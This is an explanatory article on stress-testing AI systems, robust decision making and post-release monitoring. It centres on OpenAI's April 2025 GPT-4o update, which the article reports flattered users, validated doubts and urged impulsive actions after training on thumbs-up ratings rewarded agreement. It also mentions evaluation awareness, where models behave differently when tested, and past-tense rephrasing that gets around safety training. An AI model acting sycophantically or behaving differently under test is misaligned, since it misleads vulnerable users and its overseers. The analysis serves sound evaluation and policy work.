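# Stress-Testing AI Decisions Across Scenarios and Monitoring Them After Release

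## Why a system that passed its tests can still fail in use

Stress-testing an AI system means running it under a wide range of conditions before release to find where it breaks. Monitoring means measuring it after release, when people already depend on it. Developers of chatbots, driverless cars, aircraft software and medical software do both, because a system that makes or advises on decisions will eventually meet conditions that nobody planned for. OpenAI tested an April 2025 update to its chatbot ChatGPT in several ways, but withdrew it within days of release and then published an account of what had gone wrong.

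### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI updated it every few months, and each update combined many small changes that engineers had first tested separately. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers start from a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it on examples of good answers. Then they apply reinforcement learning: the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

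OpenAI checked the result in four ways. Offline evaluations tested the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations mostly tested whether the model would help a malicious user, but also covered questions about suicide and health. Internal experts talked with the model at length, a step the company calls a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their ratings and habits with those of everyone else.

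The offline results and the A/B test both looked good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that one candidate version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. But the team responsible for the chatbot's tone said that HH felt off, too eager to prolong the conversation and to validate the user. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy (flattery and agreement at the expense of honest advice) during hands-on testing, while three employees told the reporters that the team had opened a chat channel to discuss it. Either way, OpenAI went ahead with HH because of its good test results, despite the team's doubts.

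The company had no release test for sycophancy. Its guidelines for model behaviour, the Model Spec, discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the release process included none of this work. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot answered that it had potential. Other replies validated doubts, fuelled anger or urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much weight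 on short-term feedback. The longer account, published three days later, adds that several changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Rolling back HH did not remove the problem, because the restored version, GG, from late March, was also sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. Since March, the company's leaders had been receiving strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI's investigators were then searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT;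 nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases cannot establish how many of the crises the chatbot caused, but they indicate that the harm to look for was slower and less visible than the flattery that users mocked online.

OpenAI changed its process afterwards. Problems of personality, reliability or deception can now block a release even when the metrics look good, expert spot checks count for more, and the review includes a sycophancy test. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the company also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. On the offline test, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early measurements on live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. The live figures deserve more weight, since a model trained against a score will usually improve on it,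 whether or not users get better advice. By October 2025 OpenAI had added an evaluation set for emotional reliance, described in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. By June 2026 it was simulating a model's deployment before release, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

### What failed, in more exact terms

GPT-4o was only one part of the system that failed, which also included the system prompt, a memory of earlier conversations, the rating buttons, and the people who acted on the replies. A *decision system* is an AI model together with the tools, rules and people through which its outputs become decisions or actions. The parts around the model change its behaviour. OpenAI reduced the flattery by editing the system prompt, without retraining the model, and found that memory sometimes made the flattery worse. *Safety Under Scaffolding*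 (2026) found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and that tests on the bare model gave a wrong picture of models that would be used as agents, which take actions through tools.

A *scenario* is a specified set of conditions for testing a decision system or evaluating a policy. A user asking for an opinion on a poor business plan is one scenario. The same user forty evenings later, now convinced and about to borrow money, is another, and a test set can easily include the first without the second. A *failure* is a breach of a stated requirement, such as a collision, a missed diagnosis or a harmful answer. The flattery counts as a failure because OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged it. Without that written requirement, it would have been only an unpopular change of tone that had succeeded in an A/B test.

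*Drift* is a change over time in a system's inputs, in its performance, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. OpenAI wrote that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier, and its tests had not been updated to reflect this change. An *emergent risk* arises from a system's interaction with users, other systems or institutions, and is not visible when developers test the system alone. The rating buttons created one because users gave agreeable answers better ratings, and training on those ratings made the model agree more. A test with a fixed list of questions does not include this feedback loop. Emergent risks can still be foreseeable. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

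### Four reasons why tests miss failures

Tests miss failures for at least four reasons, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes a system fails in use because nobody tested the scenario. OpenAI's safety tests concentrated on malicious users, but the people flattery could hurt were ordinary users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar case, in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Small gaps in coverage also matter, since rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to get around safety training. A developer can close a known gap fairly quickly, as OpenAI did with sycophancy, but the gaps nobody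 has identified remain. In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, Jessica asks whether developers must re-examine all of a model's behaviour whenever they add a new kind of feedback to training. She also grants that a shift in tone is harder to anticipate than the misuse of a specific piece of dangerous information, and that critics have the benefit of hindsight.

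Other failures are too rare to turn up in tests. In a sample of conversations that OpenAI analysed after the release of GPT-5, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which across ChatGPT's users would come to about 560,000 people. This figure counts users in apparent distress regardless of how the chatbot replied, so it is not a failure rate. At that rate, a random test group of 1,000 users has roughly a one in two chance (0.9993 to the power of 1,000) of including no such users. A group of 10,000 would include about seven, too few to noticeably change an average of thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI names low prevalence as one reason why emotional dependency is hard to measure. Even a test that includes the right scenario may produce only good replies, because most AI models can give different outputs to the same input.

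A test result can also go out of date. A hospital may install a new scanner, a city may redesign its junctions, or people may start bringing a system a different kind of problem, as they did with ChatGPT. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, lists new and changing contexts among the main reasons to keep measuring a system after release. More thorough testing beforehand helps little with such changes because they have not happened yet. Jessica adds that the standard of good behaviour may also change, because people revise their view of what a chatbot should do as they learn what it can do.

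Finally, a system may behave differently in tests than in use. Often this is because the evaluators use multiple-choice questions or leave out tools that the released product will have. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, a tendency known as evaluation awareness. OpenAI reported no sign of this in the GPT-4o case. Where it does occur, adding more questions of the same kind will make the result more statistically precise without correcting the error.

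One part of the April episode fits none of the four. The expert testers noticed the problem, but OpenAI overruled them because it had no agreed way to weigh an impression against a metric. Better tests would have helped, and so would a better rule for acting on the evidence it already had.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

Rare failures are manageable in principle if their rate is known. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where one can calculate the chances, from uncertainty, where one cannot. An engineer designing a sea wall for a coast with very long records of storm surges faces risk in this sense, because the records give a probability for each height of water. The engineer can then weigh the cost of a higher wall against the expected damage. The course notes *Deep uncertainty* use storm surge as their example of well-established probabilities and place AI's long-term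 effect on society at the opposite end of the range.

*Deep uncertainty* exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely different futures are or how actions lead to outcomes. The DMDU Society, a professional association for decision making under deep uncertainty, also includes disagreement about which consequences to consider and how much each one matters. OpenAI faced all of these to some degree in April 2025. Its engineers did not know how the new reward signals would combine. Nobody had a good figure for how many users were vulnerable. OpenAI spoke of a very small percentage, while mental health professionals pointed to studies in which 5% to 15% of the population is prone to delusional thinking. Part of the difficulty is that these figures measure different things. The staff also disagreed about how to weigh a chatbot that people return to against one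 that tells them unwelcome things.

If a developer gives every possible outcome the same probability, they can calculate expected utility, but the result depends on how the outcomes are listed. With two outcomes, "harmless" and "harmful", the probability of harm is one half. Splitting "harmful" into "harmful to a few" and "harmful to many" raises it to two thirds, although nothing in the world has changed. Some people doubt that deep uncertainty is a separate category. A comment on the forum post *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* argues that if you cannot do better than giving each of n outcomes a probability of 1/n, that is a legitimate distribution. The commenter is right that a developer has to decide anyway, and that every decision assumes some odds. But when those odds depend on an arbitrary choice of list, it seems wise to check how the decision would fare under other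 odds.

The boundary between what can and cannot be measured can also shift. Once GPT-5 was in use, OpenAI could sample live conversations to measure how common sycophancy was, a question that had been open in April. The effect of months of daily use on a person's judgement did not become measurable as quickly.

### Uncertainty as a design variable

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the US policy research organisation RAND, calls the traditional procedure "predict-then-act". Analysts settle on a best forecast and then look for the choice that is optimal if the forecast is right. In the alternative approach, the designer lists the unknowns and gives each a range instead of a best guess. They then run the candidate system across many combinations of values, record where it breaches a requirement, change the design and run it again.

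A designer can change the system, the limits within which it may operate, or the fallback for when it reaches those limits. Suppose simulations show that a driverless car fails to detect pedestrians when heavy rain and low sun coincide. The designer can fit better sensors, keep the car off the road in such weather, or have it slow down and pull over when its view degrades. The choice depends on how each option performs across the whole range of weather, including weather the designer thinks unlikely.

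For the GPT-4o update, the unknowns might have included the length of conversations, the share of users in distress, the use of memory, and the weight of thumbs-up ratings in training. A version somewhat less popular than HH in the A/B test could have been the better choice if its flattery stayed low in long conversations that used memory and involved distressed users. The fallback would have needed the same testing. OpenAI had an earlier version ready and restored it within about a day, but that version had a milder form of the same fault.

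Testing across scenarios has drawbacks. Ten unknowns with three values each make 59,049 combinations, so designers have to sample or search. Very wide ranges can make every candidate look unacceptable, or favour one that is too cautious to be much use. Designers also can't vary an unknown they haven't listed.

Developers and regulators therefore combine choosing designs and policies that hold up across many futures, searching scenarios for failures before release, and monitoring the system and the components it interacts with once it is at least partly in real use. Advocates of these approaches disagree about how far to rely on each. They dispute whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use, whether anyone can forecast failures too rare to appear in a test, and whether monitoring finds new risks before they do serious harm. Decisions about when to release a system whose risks are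 still uncertain, and about who must test it, monitor it and report what goes wrong, depend on the answers.

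## Choosing decisions that hold up across many possible futures

Robust decision making (RDM) is a method for choosing a plan when nobody can say how likely different futures are. A *robust decision* performs acceptably across a wide range of futures, though it may not be the best in any of them. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed RDM at RAND around 2000, and analysts have used it mostly in fields such as water supply, flooding and climate policy. They take a proposed plan, simulate it in hundreds or thousands of futures, and look for the conditions under which it fails. They consider how likely those conditions are only at the end.

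### Why start with the plan

Predict-then-act works well when the forecast is accurate and nobody disputes it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how, in other cases, the parties either argue about the forecast instead of the plan, or agree on a forecast and choose a plan that fails when the future turns out differently. It is easier to ask which conditions would make a plan fail than to predict the future. Analysts can answer that question within a model without knowing any probabilities, and two people with opposite expectations can both accept the answer. They also learn which uncertainties are worth arguing about. In RAND's published examples, most of the unknowns made little difference to the choice.

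One of those examples concerns terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial property against terrorism, and in 2002 the US Congress agreed to compensate them for losses from very large attacks if they offered cover again. In 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew this guarantee. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost taxpayers money, but both assumed that without it a future Congress would pay uninsured owners nothing after an attack. RAND instead ran a model over thousands of combinations of 17 unknowns. The two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. At almost any share above zero, the guarantee saved money, so the official conclusion had depended on one doubtful assumption. Congress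 renewed the guarantee, and by RAND's own assessment its analysis played a significant part in the debate.

Models used this way can be useful even if they can't predict what will happen. During the Falklands War of 1982, while the British fleet was still at sea, sceptics at RAND challenged the combat modellers there to predict the fighting. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, thinks prediction was the wrong test. A model too crude to predict a war might still have helped the British decide which forces to bring, because it can show what follows from each set of assumptions.

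### The four steps

Suppose a hospital is considering an AI tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The example is invented, but it follows the steps of a real RDM analysis.

To structure the decision, the hospital's staff, managers and patients' representatives first list what they want to achieve, what they could do, what they don't know, and how these connect. RAND calls this list XLRM, for external uncertainties (X), policy levers (L), relationships (R) and measures of performance (M). Here the measure might be the number of urgent patients who wait too long. The levers are introducing the tool everywhere, introducing it in stages, or waiting. The uncertainties include the mix of patients and how often nurses override the tool. A computer simulation of the emergency department represents the relationships.

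Analysts then run every option in a sample of futures, each with a different combination of values for the unknowns. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), which applies the method to green space and stress in cities, draws its sample with a Latin hypercube. This technique divides the range of each unknown into equal slices and draws from every slice, so a modest number of runs covers the whole range.

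In the third step, the analysts mark each run as a success or a failure and search for the conditions that the failures share. The fourth step is to weigh the trade-offs. An option that prevents most of the failures may be expensive or do worse in ordinary conditions, and the people responsible, not the computer, have to decide whether it is worth it. Often they start over with a new option that somebody thought of after seeing how the old ones failed.

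### Comparing the options

Three futures are enough to show the arithmetic. In the first, the triage tool stays as accurate as it was in testing. In the second, the mix of patients changes, perhaps because a nearby clinic closes, and the tool becomes less accurate. In the third, staff over-rely on the tool and stop catching its errors. The table gives an invented loss for each option in each future, in units that combine harm to patients with cost. The numbers in brackets are *regret*, which is how much worse an option does in a given future than the best option for that future.

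| Option | Accuracy holds | Patients change | Staff over-rely | Worst-case loss | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rollout | 10 (0) | 60 (25) | 80 (40) | 80 | 40 |
| Staged rollout | 20 (10) | 35 (0) | 40 (0) | 40 | 10 |
| Waiting | 45 (35) | 45 (10) | 45 (5) | 45 | 35 |

Write L(a, f) for the loss of option a in future f, and p(f) for the probability of that future. Then:

- Expected loss of a = the sum, over all futures f, of p(f) × L(a, f)
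- Worst-case loss of a = the largest L(a, f) over all futures f
- Regret of a in f = L(a, f) − the smallest L(b, f) over all available options b
- Maximum regret of a = the largest regret of a over all futures f

Under each rule, the hospital picks the option with the smallest result, but only the expected-loss rule requires probabilities. Lecture slides from the University of Milan (2024) credit the worst-case rule to the mathematician Abraham Wald. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, a rule known as minimax regret.

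Staged rollout is the best option under both of the other rules, with a worst-case loss of 40 and a maximum regret of 10. Waiting does worse than staged rollout in all three futures, so no probabilities could justify it, and the choice is between full and staged rollout. If p is the probability that accuracy holds and the other two futures are equally likely, full rollout has an expected loss of 70 − 60p and staged rollout has one of 37.5 − 17.5p. Full rollout has the lower expected loss only if p is more than about 76%.

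This threshold is more useful than a best guess at p. If a medical director puts the chance at 40% and a vendor puts it at 70%, both should still choose staged rollout. If the vendor says 90%, they would choose differently, but they can focus their argument on the evidence that accuracy will hold. The assumption that the other two futures are equally likely matters little, because the threshold would be 80% if over-reliance were the only danger and about 71% if a change in patients were the only one.

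Many RDM studies use a looser rule, the domain criterion, which favours the option that does well enough in the largest number of futures. If the hospital accepts any loss up to 40, staged rollout passes in all three futures, full rollout in one and waiting in none. If it instead accepts any regret up to 10, waiting passes in two. Choosing loss or regret as the measure can therefore change how the options rank, and Lempert includes this choice in the first step for the parties to discuss.

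*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) compares possible futures, or rival views of how likely they are, to voters. Counting only the futures in which each option is best can split the vote between similar options. If the hospital listed two nearly identical versions of staged rollout, they would split the futures in which staging is best, and full rollout might come out ahead of both. Counting the futures in which each option is good enough avoids this problem, as approval voting does by letting each voter back every acceptable candidate.

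Minimax regret is harder to work out than a table of nine numbers makes it look. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) reports that economists know the exact rule in very few cases, and it develops a way to approximate such rules by computer. RDM analysts mostly avoid this problem by comparing a short list of plans over a finite sample of futures.

### Finding the conditions that break a plan

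Analysts can see where full rollout goes wrong when there are only three futures, but with 1,000 futures and a dozen unknowns they need a search procedure. *Scenario discovery* means searching for a short description of the conditions under which failures concentrate. The usual algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which looks for a "box", meaning a range for each of a few unknowns. A box for the triage tool might be "more than 30% of patients are over 75, and nurses accept more than 95% of the tool's rankings".

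PRIM starts with a box that contains every run. According to the documentation of TMIP-EMAT, a software package for exploratory modelling, the algorithm then takes each unknown and tries cutting off the runs with the lowest values, then those with the highest. It keeps whichever cut best concentrates the failures in the remaining runs, then repeats this on the smaller box until it meets a stopping rule. Each cut removes only a small share of the runs, often 5% or 10%, so a poor early cut does limited damage.

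Analysts judge a box by two measures. *Coverage* is the share of all failures that fall inside the box, and *density* is the share of futures inside the box that are failures. Suppose the triage plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, and PRIM finds a box holding 220 futures, 164 of them failures. Coverage is 164/200, or 82%, and density is 164/220, or about 75%. Only 20% of all 1,000 futures are failures, so the hospital can learn a good deal from the box about which conditions to worry about. However, the box misses 36 failures and includes 56 futures in which the plan works.

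Raising density usually lowers coverage. In a worked example, EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* applies PRIM to 882 runs, 89 of which are cases of interest. The final box contains 45 runs, all of them cases of interest, so its density is 100%, but its coverage is only about half. Its description also restricts six unknowns, and a planner might well prefer a less dense box that restricts only two.

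A good box can show that a plan fails only when several things go wrong together. In 2007 RAND tested the long-term plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, in 200 futures. The plan missed its cost goal in nearly 120 of them. Lempert and colleagues report that a combination of three of the six unknowns explained the failures: at least 10% less rain, at least a 3% drop in the share of rain that seeps into the aquifers, and larger-than-expected effects of climate change on imported water.

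According to *REDS* (2019), PRIM may draw noticeably different boxes from different samples of the same simulation. *REDS* proposes training a machine-learning model to imitate the simulation, using it to label many more futures with little computation, and running PRIM on the larger set. This gave better results on simulations of an electrical grid and on 32 test functions. The course notes *Exploratory Modeling & Scenario Discovery* list decision trees and logistic regression as alternatives. Trees are easy to read but can also be unstable, and logistic regression assumes that a straight line separates success from failure. If two methods find roughly the same conditions, the hospital can be more confident that the weakness is in the plan and isn't an artifact of the sample.

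### Plans that change course

Once planners know what could make a plan fail, they can prepare for it without taking every precaution at once. An *adaptive plan* combines actions to take now with signposts (conditions to keep measuring), trigger values for those signposts, and responses prepared in advance. In the triage example, the hospital could begin with two wards and track how often nurses override the tool. If overrides fell below 2% while audits still found errors in 5% of rankings, the hospital would hide the tool's ranking until each nurse had entered their own. Trigger values, like alarm thresholds in a running system, need to be set carefully to avoid false alarms without delaying the response to real problems.

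In simulations for the Inland Empire study, RAND kept the agency's near-term actions the same but had managers compare projected supply and demand every five years and take corrective action if the gap exceeded a preset threshold. That alone cut the number of high-cost futures from nearly 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded water recycling and the storage of surplus water for dry years, which left 25. Taking every precaution immediately would have eliminated almost all of them but been harder to carry out.

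These results assume that managers will follow the plan in 2030, because simulated managers always act when a trigger is reached. Real managers may not act if they have a new boss or a smaller budget, or if they have come to rely on the system they are supposed to switch off. For example, a 2000 study by RAND researchers tested a carbon tax that would rise over time and reset during a recession, but did not examine how one legislature could bind the next to such a rule.

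Signposts also have to cover changes that the designers assumed would not happen. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) computes the policy with the smallest maximum regret for an investor who does not know an asset's average return, assuming that the average never changes. The policy commits to what it learns from early returns and fails to adapt when the average later shifts. A triage tool that the hospital tuned closely to its first year of patients could fail in the same way.

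### The Colorado River Basin Study

The Colorado River supplies water and power to nearly 40 million people in the south-western United States and irrigates more than 4.5 million acres. Demand is rising, and climate research suggests that the river could carry much less water than in the past, though nobody knows how much less. In 2010 the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages the river's main dams, and seven states began studying how the system would cope over the next 50 years. The Bureau hired RAND to evaluate RDM for the study, then used RDM to structure the analysis. A second chapter in the same volume as Lempert's, also titled *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes the work.

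The analysts combined many possible sequences of river flow, drawn from historical records, tree-ring-style records of past climate, and climate models, with six scenarios for demand and two for how managers would operate the reservoirs. This gave 23,508 futures. For each one, the Bureau's existing simulation of the river calculated monthly conditions from 2012 to 2060. Two of the main requirements were that enough water flow from the upper states to the lower ones, and that the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, stay above 1,000 feet.

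Under current management, both requirements failed in many futures. Scenario discovery showed that the lower states were vulnerable when the long-term average flow was below 15 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres) and there was also an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million. The historical record already contained such conditions, so the planners could take this weakness seriously whatever they thought of climate models.

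The study then tested four portfolios of measures such as conservation, desalination and wastewater reuse. Each was an adaptive plan. Every year, the simulated managers checked the levels of the two largest reservoirs and the flow over the previous five years. If these fell below set thresholds, they started the next measure on a list ranked by cost-effectiveness. In futures with declining supply, the two portfolios that most emphasized reliability led to the fewest years of critically low water in Lake Mead, at $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A portfolio with more environmentally focused measures protected the lake less well but cost less, at $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion.

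In a 2015 follow-up, Bloom compared adaptive plans with fixed ones, measuring regret as the extra water that would have been needed to keep Lake Mead at 1,000 feet. Leaving management unchanged did badly in dry futures, and carrying out every measure regardless of conditions did badly in wet ones. The adaptive plans performed more evenly, but none was best in every future. Those with more sensitive triggers missed fewer goals, but their costs varied more widely. Bloom also found that if planners put the chance of a severe decline in supply at about 30% or more, even the full list of measures would probably not be enough, and the region would need to consider larger changes such as new water pricing and markets.

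The states went ahead with the measures they were least likely to regret. That is good evidence that RDM can help parties with conflicting interests agree on where they are vulnerable and what to do first. It will take decades to find out whether they chose well.

### What the results depend on

Every count of failing futures depends on the model and the ranges that analysts chose. The Inland Empire agency had ignored climate change in its original plan, and no number of simulations of the other unknowns would have exposed the problem. If a hospital's simulation assumes that nurses always notice a badly wrong ranking, over-reliance will never appear as a cause of failure. RDM analysts respond by inviting people who disagree to add their own futures and by looking for counterexamples. The carbon tax study had 30 unknowns and 1,611 futures, but its conclusion (that a tax together with technology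 subsidies was more robust than a tax alone) rested on a close look at only six of the unknowns. The researchers then used an algorithm to search the other unknowns for futures that would overturn the conclusion, and it found none. Such a search can catch overlooked combinations, but it can't repair a wrong model, which is a weakness of predict-then-act too.

Mogensen and Thorstad object that calling a plan robust because it works in most futures requires counting futures, and that counting them equally looks a lot like giving each the same probability, which deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out. The count then depends on how analysts draw up the futures, just as the equal odds for "harmless" and "harmful" depended on how the outcomes were drawn up. Mogensen and Thorstad partly defend analyses that count probability distributions instead, because if no single distribution is correct,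 weighing up the set does not mean guessing which one is true. They find the objection harder to evade when analysts count futures, because exactly one of those will happen.

Counts of futures, such as "120 of 200," matter less than the conditions that scenario discovery finds and the probabilities at which the best choice changes. The 76% threshold in the triage example does not depend on how many futures of each kind an analyst simulated. A hospital that reads "fails in 20% of futures" as "has a 20% chance of failing" has misunderstood the result, and analysts who publish such percentages without a warning make that mistake easy.

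A weakness of regret is that it depends on which options are compared. Suppose the hospital adds restricted use, in which the tool ranks only patients with minor injuries, with losses of 28, 30 and 33 in the three futures. Staged rollout still has the smallest maximum regret, at 10 compared with 18 for restricted use. The hospital then considers having a second nurse recheck every patient, which is slow and costly but works very well when staff over-rely on the tool. Its losses are 70, 60 and 15, and the hospital rejects it because its maximum regret is 60. However, including it in the comparison lowers the smallest loss in the third future to 15, which raises the maximum regret of staged rollout to 25 and leaves that of restricted use at 18. The rejected option has therefore changed the hospital's choice from staged rollout to restricted use.

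Defenders of regret can say that a new option is sometimes informative because it shows that the hospital could do much better in the third future than anyone had realised. It would then be sensible to look for a cheaper way to get that benefit. Still, a ranking that changes when someone adds a bad option to the list is open to manipulation. Mogensen and Thorstad argue against using regret to define what counts as good enough. Many RDM studies report absolute losses beside regret, which at least makes the effect visible.

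The worst-case rule has the opposite fault, because a single terrible future can determine the choice. If we add a cyberattack that shuts down the hospital's network, with losses of 300 for full rollout, 300 for staged rollout and 295 for waiting, the rule now selects waiting. It does so to save five points in a future that is terrible whatever the hospital does. Puppe and Schlag (2006) examined the mathematical principles that normally single out the worst-case rule, and found that if some futures are always worse than all the others, ignoring them no longer conflicts with those principles. The worst-case policy for the investor in *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* is also too cautious, because it treats the average return as the value in its range closest to zero, however good the observed returns are.

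Minimax regret works well for this cyberattack because the attack adds regrets of only 5, 5 and 0. It works less well if waiting would have limited the loss to 100, because both other options would then have a regret of 200 and waiting would have the lowest maximum regret however unlikely the attack was. The hospital can again calculate the probability at which its choice should change. If the other three futures are equally likely, waiting has a lower expected loss than staged rollout only if the chance of the attack is above about 6%. Security staff may be confident that the chance is lower than that even if they can't estimate it precisely.

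None of this shows whether people who use RDM make better decisions in the long run. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the method is too new to have a record on policies that play out over many decades, and that existing evaluations cover how people use and perceive the tools. Lempert also calls for much more evaluation. For now, support for RDM comes mainly from the reasoning behind it and from studies such as the Colorado one.

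### How far the method has reached AI policy

RAND researchers have used this kind of analysis to study when regulators should allow driverless cars on the road. No published study appears to have tested a proposed policy for general-purpose AI models across thousands of simulated futures to find the conditions under which it fails. Researchers have completed other kinds of studies and are making a growing number of proposals.

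Among the completed work, *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) is the closest to the triage example. It simulates an organisation that decides, step by step, how much authority to give an AI system, and tests its policy with AI that is reliable, noisy, improving or deteriorating. The policy gave the AI less authority as its behaviour got worse and more as the evidence improved. This stress-tests an adaptive rule under a few chosen conditions, but doesn't search broadly for conditions that would defeat it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to work out what rival countries are likely to do in a race towards AI with human-level abilities across most tasks (AGI). RAND has also run two-hour exercises in which participants respond to an imagined AI crisis. Girven describes their purpose as preparedness, not prediction.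 The exercises can reveal where officials hesitate, but each covers only one scenario.

The most detailed proposal comes from Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Leading AI developers already have policies that resemble adaptive plans. If tests show that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous capability, the company must add safeguards or hold back release. Mengesha objects that the triggers are internal to each company and sorted by type of hazard. They do not cover, for example, psychological harm that builds up among vulnerable users over long periods, which is close to what happened with GPT-4o. Governments and cloud providers also cannot learn from them what the company will do once a trigger is met.

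Mengesha therefore proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what they would do in each one, what threshold would trigger their response and what resources they would use. A public authority would compare the filings to find gaps and conflicts. To discourage empty promises, companies might post bonds they would lose if they failed to act. Mengesha concedes that the scenarios could be too narrow, organisations might file plans they could not carry out, filing might create false confidence, and industry or officials might capture the process. The registry would use the "if this, then that" part of adaptive planning. Filing plans would not by itself show whether they work, but Mengesha also wants regular exercises to test them.

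Other proposals are more general. The forum post *Rebooting AI Governance* argued early on for applying these methods to AI. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that governments avoid relying on any one forecast of progress to 2030, sort uses of AI by risk, and revise controls as evidence comes in. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes. They argue that this strategy is robust but do not test it computationally. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) finds that prominent AI rules already include ways to revise them, but that these work only if regulators have up-to-date information about the AI systems.

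The main obstacle to a full study is probably the lack of a simulation. The Colorado planners started with a simulation of their river that the Bureau already used for long-term planning. AI policymakers have nothing comparable that links, for example, a rule about releasing AI models to its harms and benefits. Lempert notes that the cost of building such simulations already keeps many decision-makers from using RDM. A simulation for exploring AI policy would not need to predict well, but its builders would have to specify how users, competitors and governments might react to a release, and people who disagree about AI risk also disagree about many of those reactions.

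## Searching scenarios for failures before release

Engineers often have a usable simulation of the road or airspace around a single machine, whereas policymakers have no simulation of what follows from releasing an AI model. Engineers can therefore look for failures before anybody depends on the machine. A simulated collision harms nobody, and engineers can replay it second by second, change the design and rerun the same scenario. After a real collision, the record is usually incomplete.

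Engineers can also search for collisions instead of relying on random trials. Suppose a collision happens only when eight unlucky events occur in a row, each with one chance in ten. Random trials would produce it about once in 100 million runs. If the engineers could tell after each event whether a run was on course for a collision, they could keep the unlucky beginning and retry only the next event. That would take about ten tries per event, or 80 in total. Real simulators provide less information, such as how close two aircraft came to each other, but even this can help a lot. When researchers tested aircraft software, this kind of search found near-collisions, while random trials with the same computing time found none.

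### The parts of a stress test

A stress test needs a *system under test*, such as the software that brakes a car, and an *environment*, which is everything the system responds to. The tester chooses the *disturbances*, the parts of the environment that vary from run to run, such as a gust of wind, a pedestrian's sudden step, or a sensor error. A *requirement* defines what counts as a failure, precisely enough for a computer to check.

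*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example in which a simulated car approaches a crosswalk at about 25 miles an hour while one or two pedestrians cross, and must not hit anyone. The system under test is a simple driving model that treats the nearest pedestrian in the road like a vehicle ahead and tries to keep a safe distance. At each time step, the tester sets six numbers for each pedestrian: acceleration along and across the road, and the errors in the car's measurements of position and velocity in both directions.

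A search can only target failures that the requirement covers. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it could have simulated any number of conversations with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o without rejecting it.

### Any failure, or the most likely one

In computer science, *falsification* means searching for any failure at all. This is enough when a requirement should hold without exception, such as that a car's doors never unlock at speed. But on a public road, some failures are always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into your lane too late for any driving software to prevent a crash. Falsification may keep finding cases like this, from which the designer learns very little.

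In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) look for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. The designer may reasonably leave the system alone if even that sequence is extremely improbable, but should improve it if the sequence involves only an inattentive pedestrian and a slightly wrong sensor reading.

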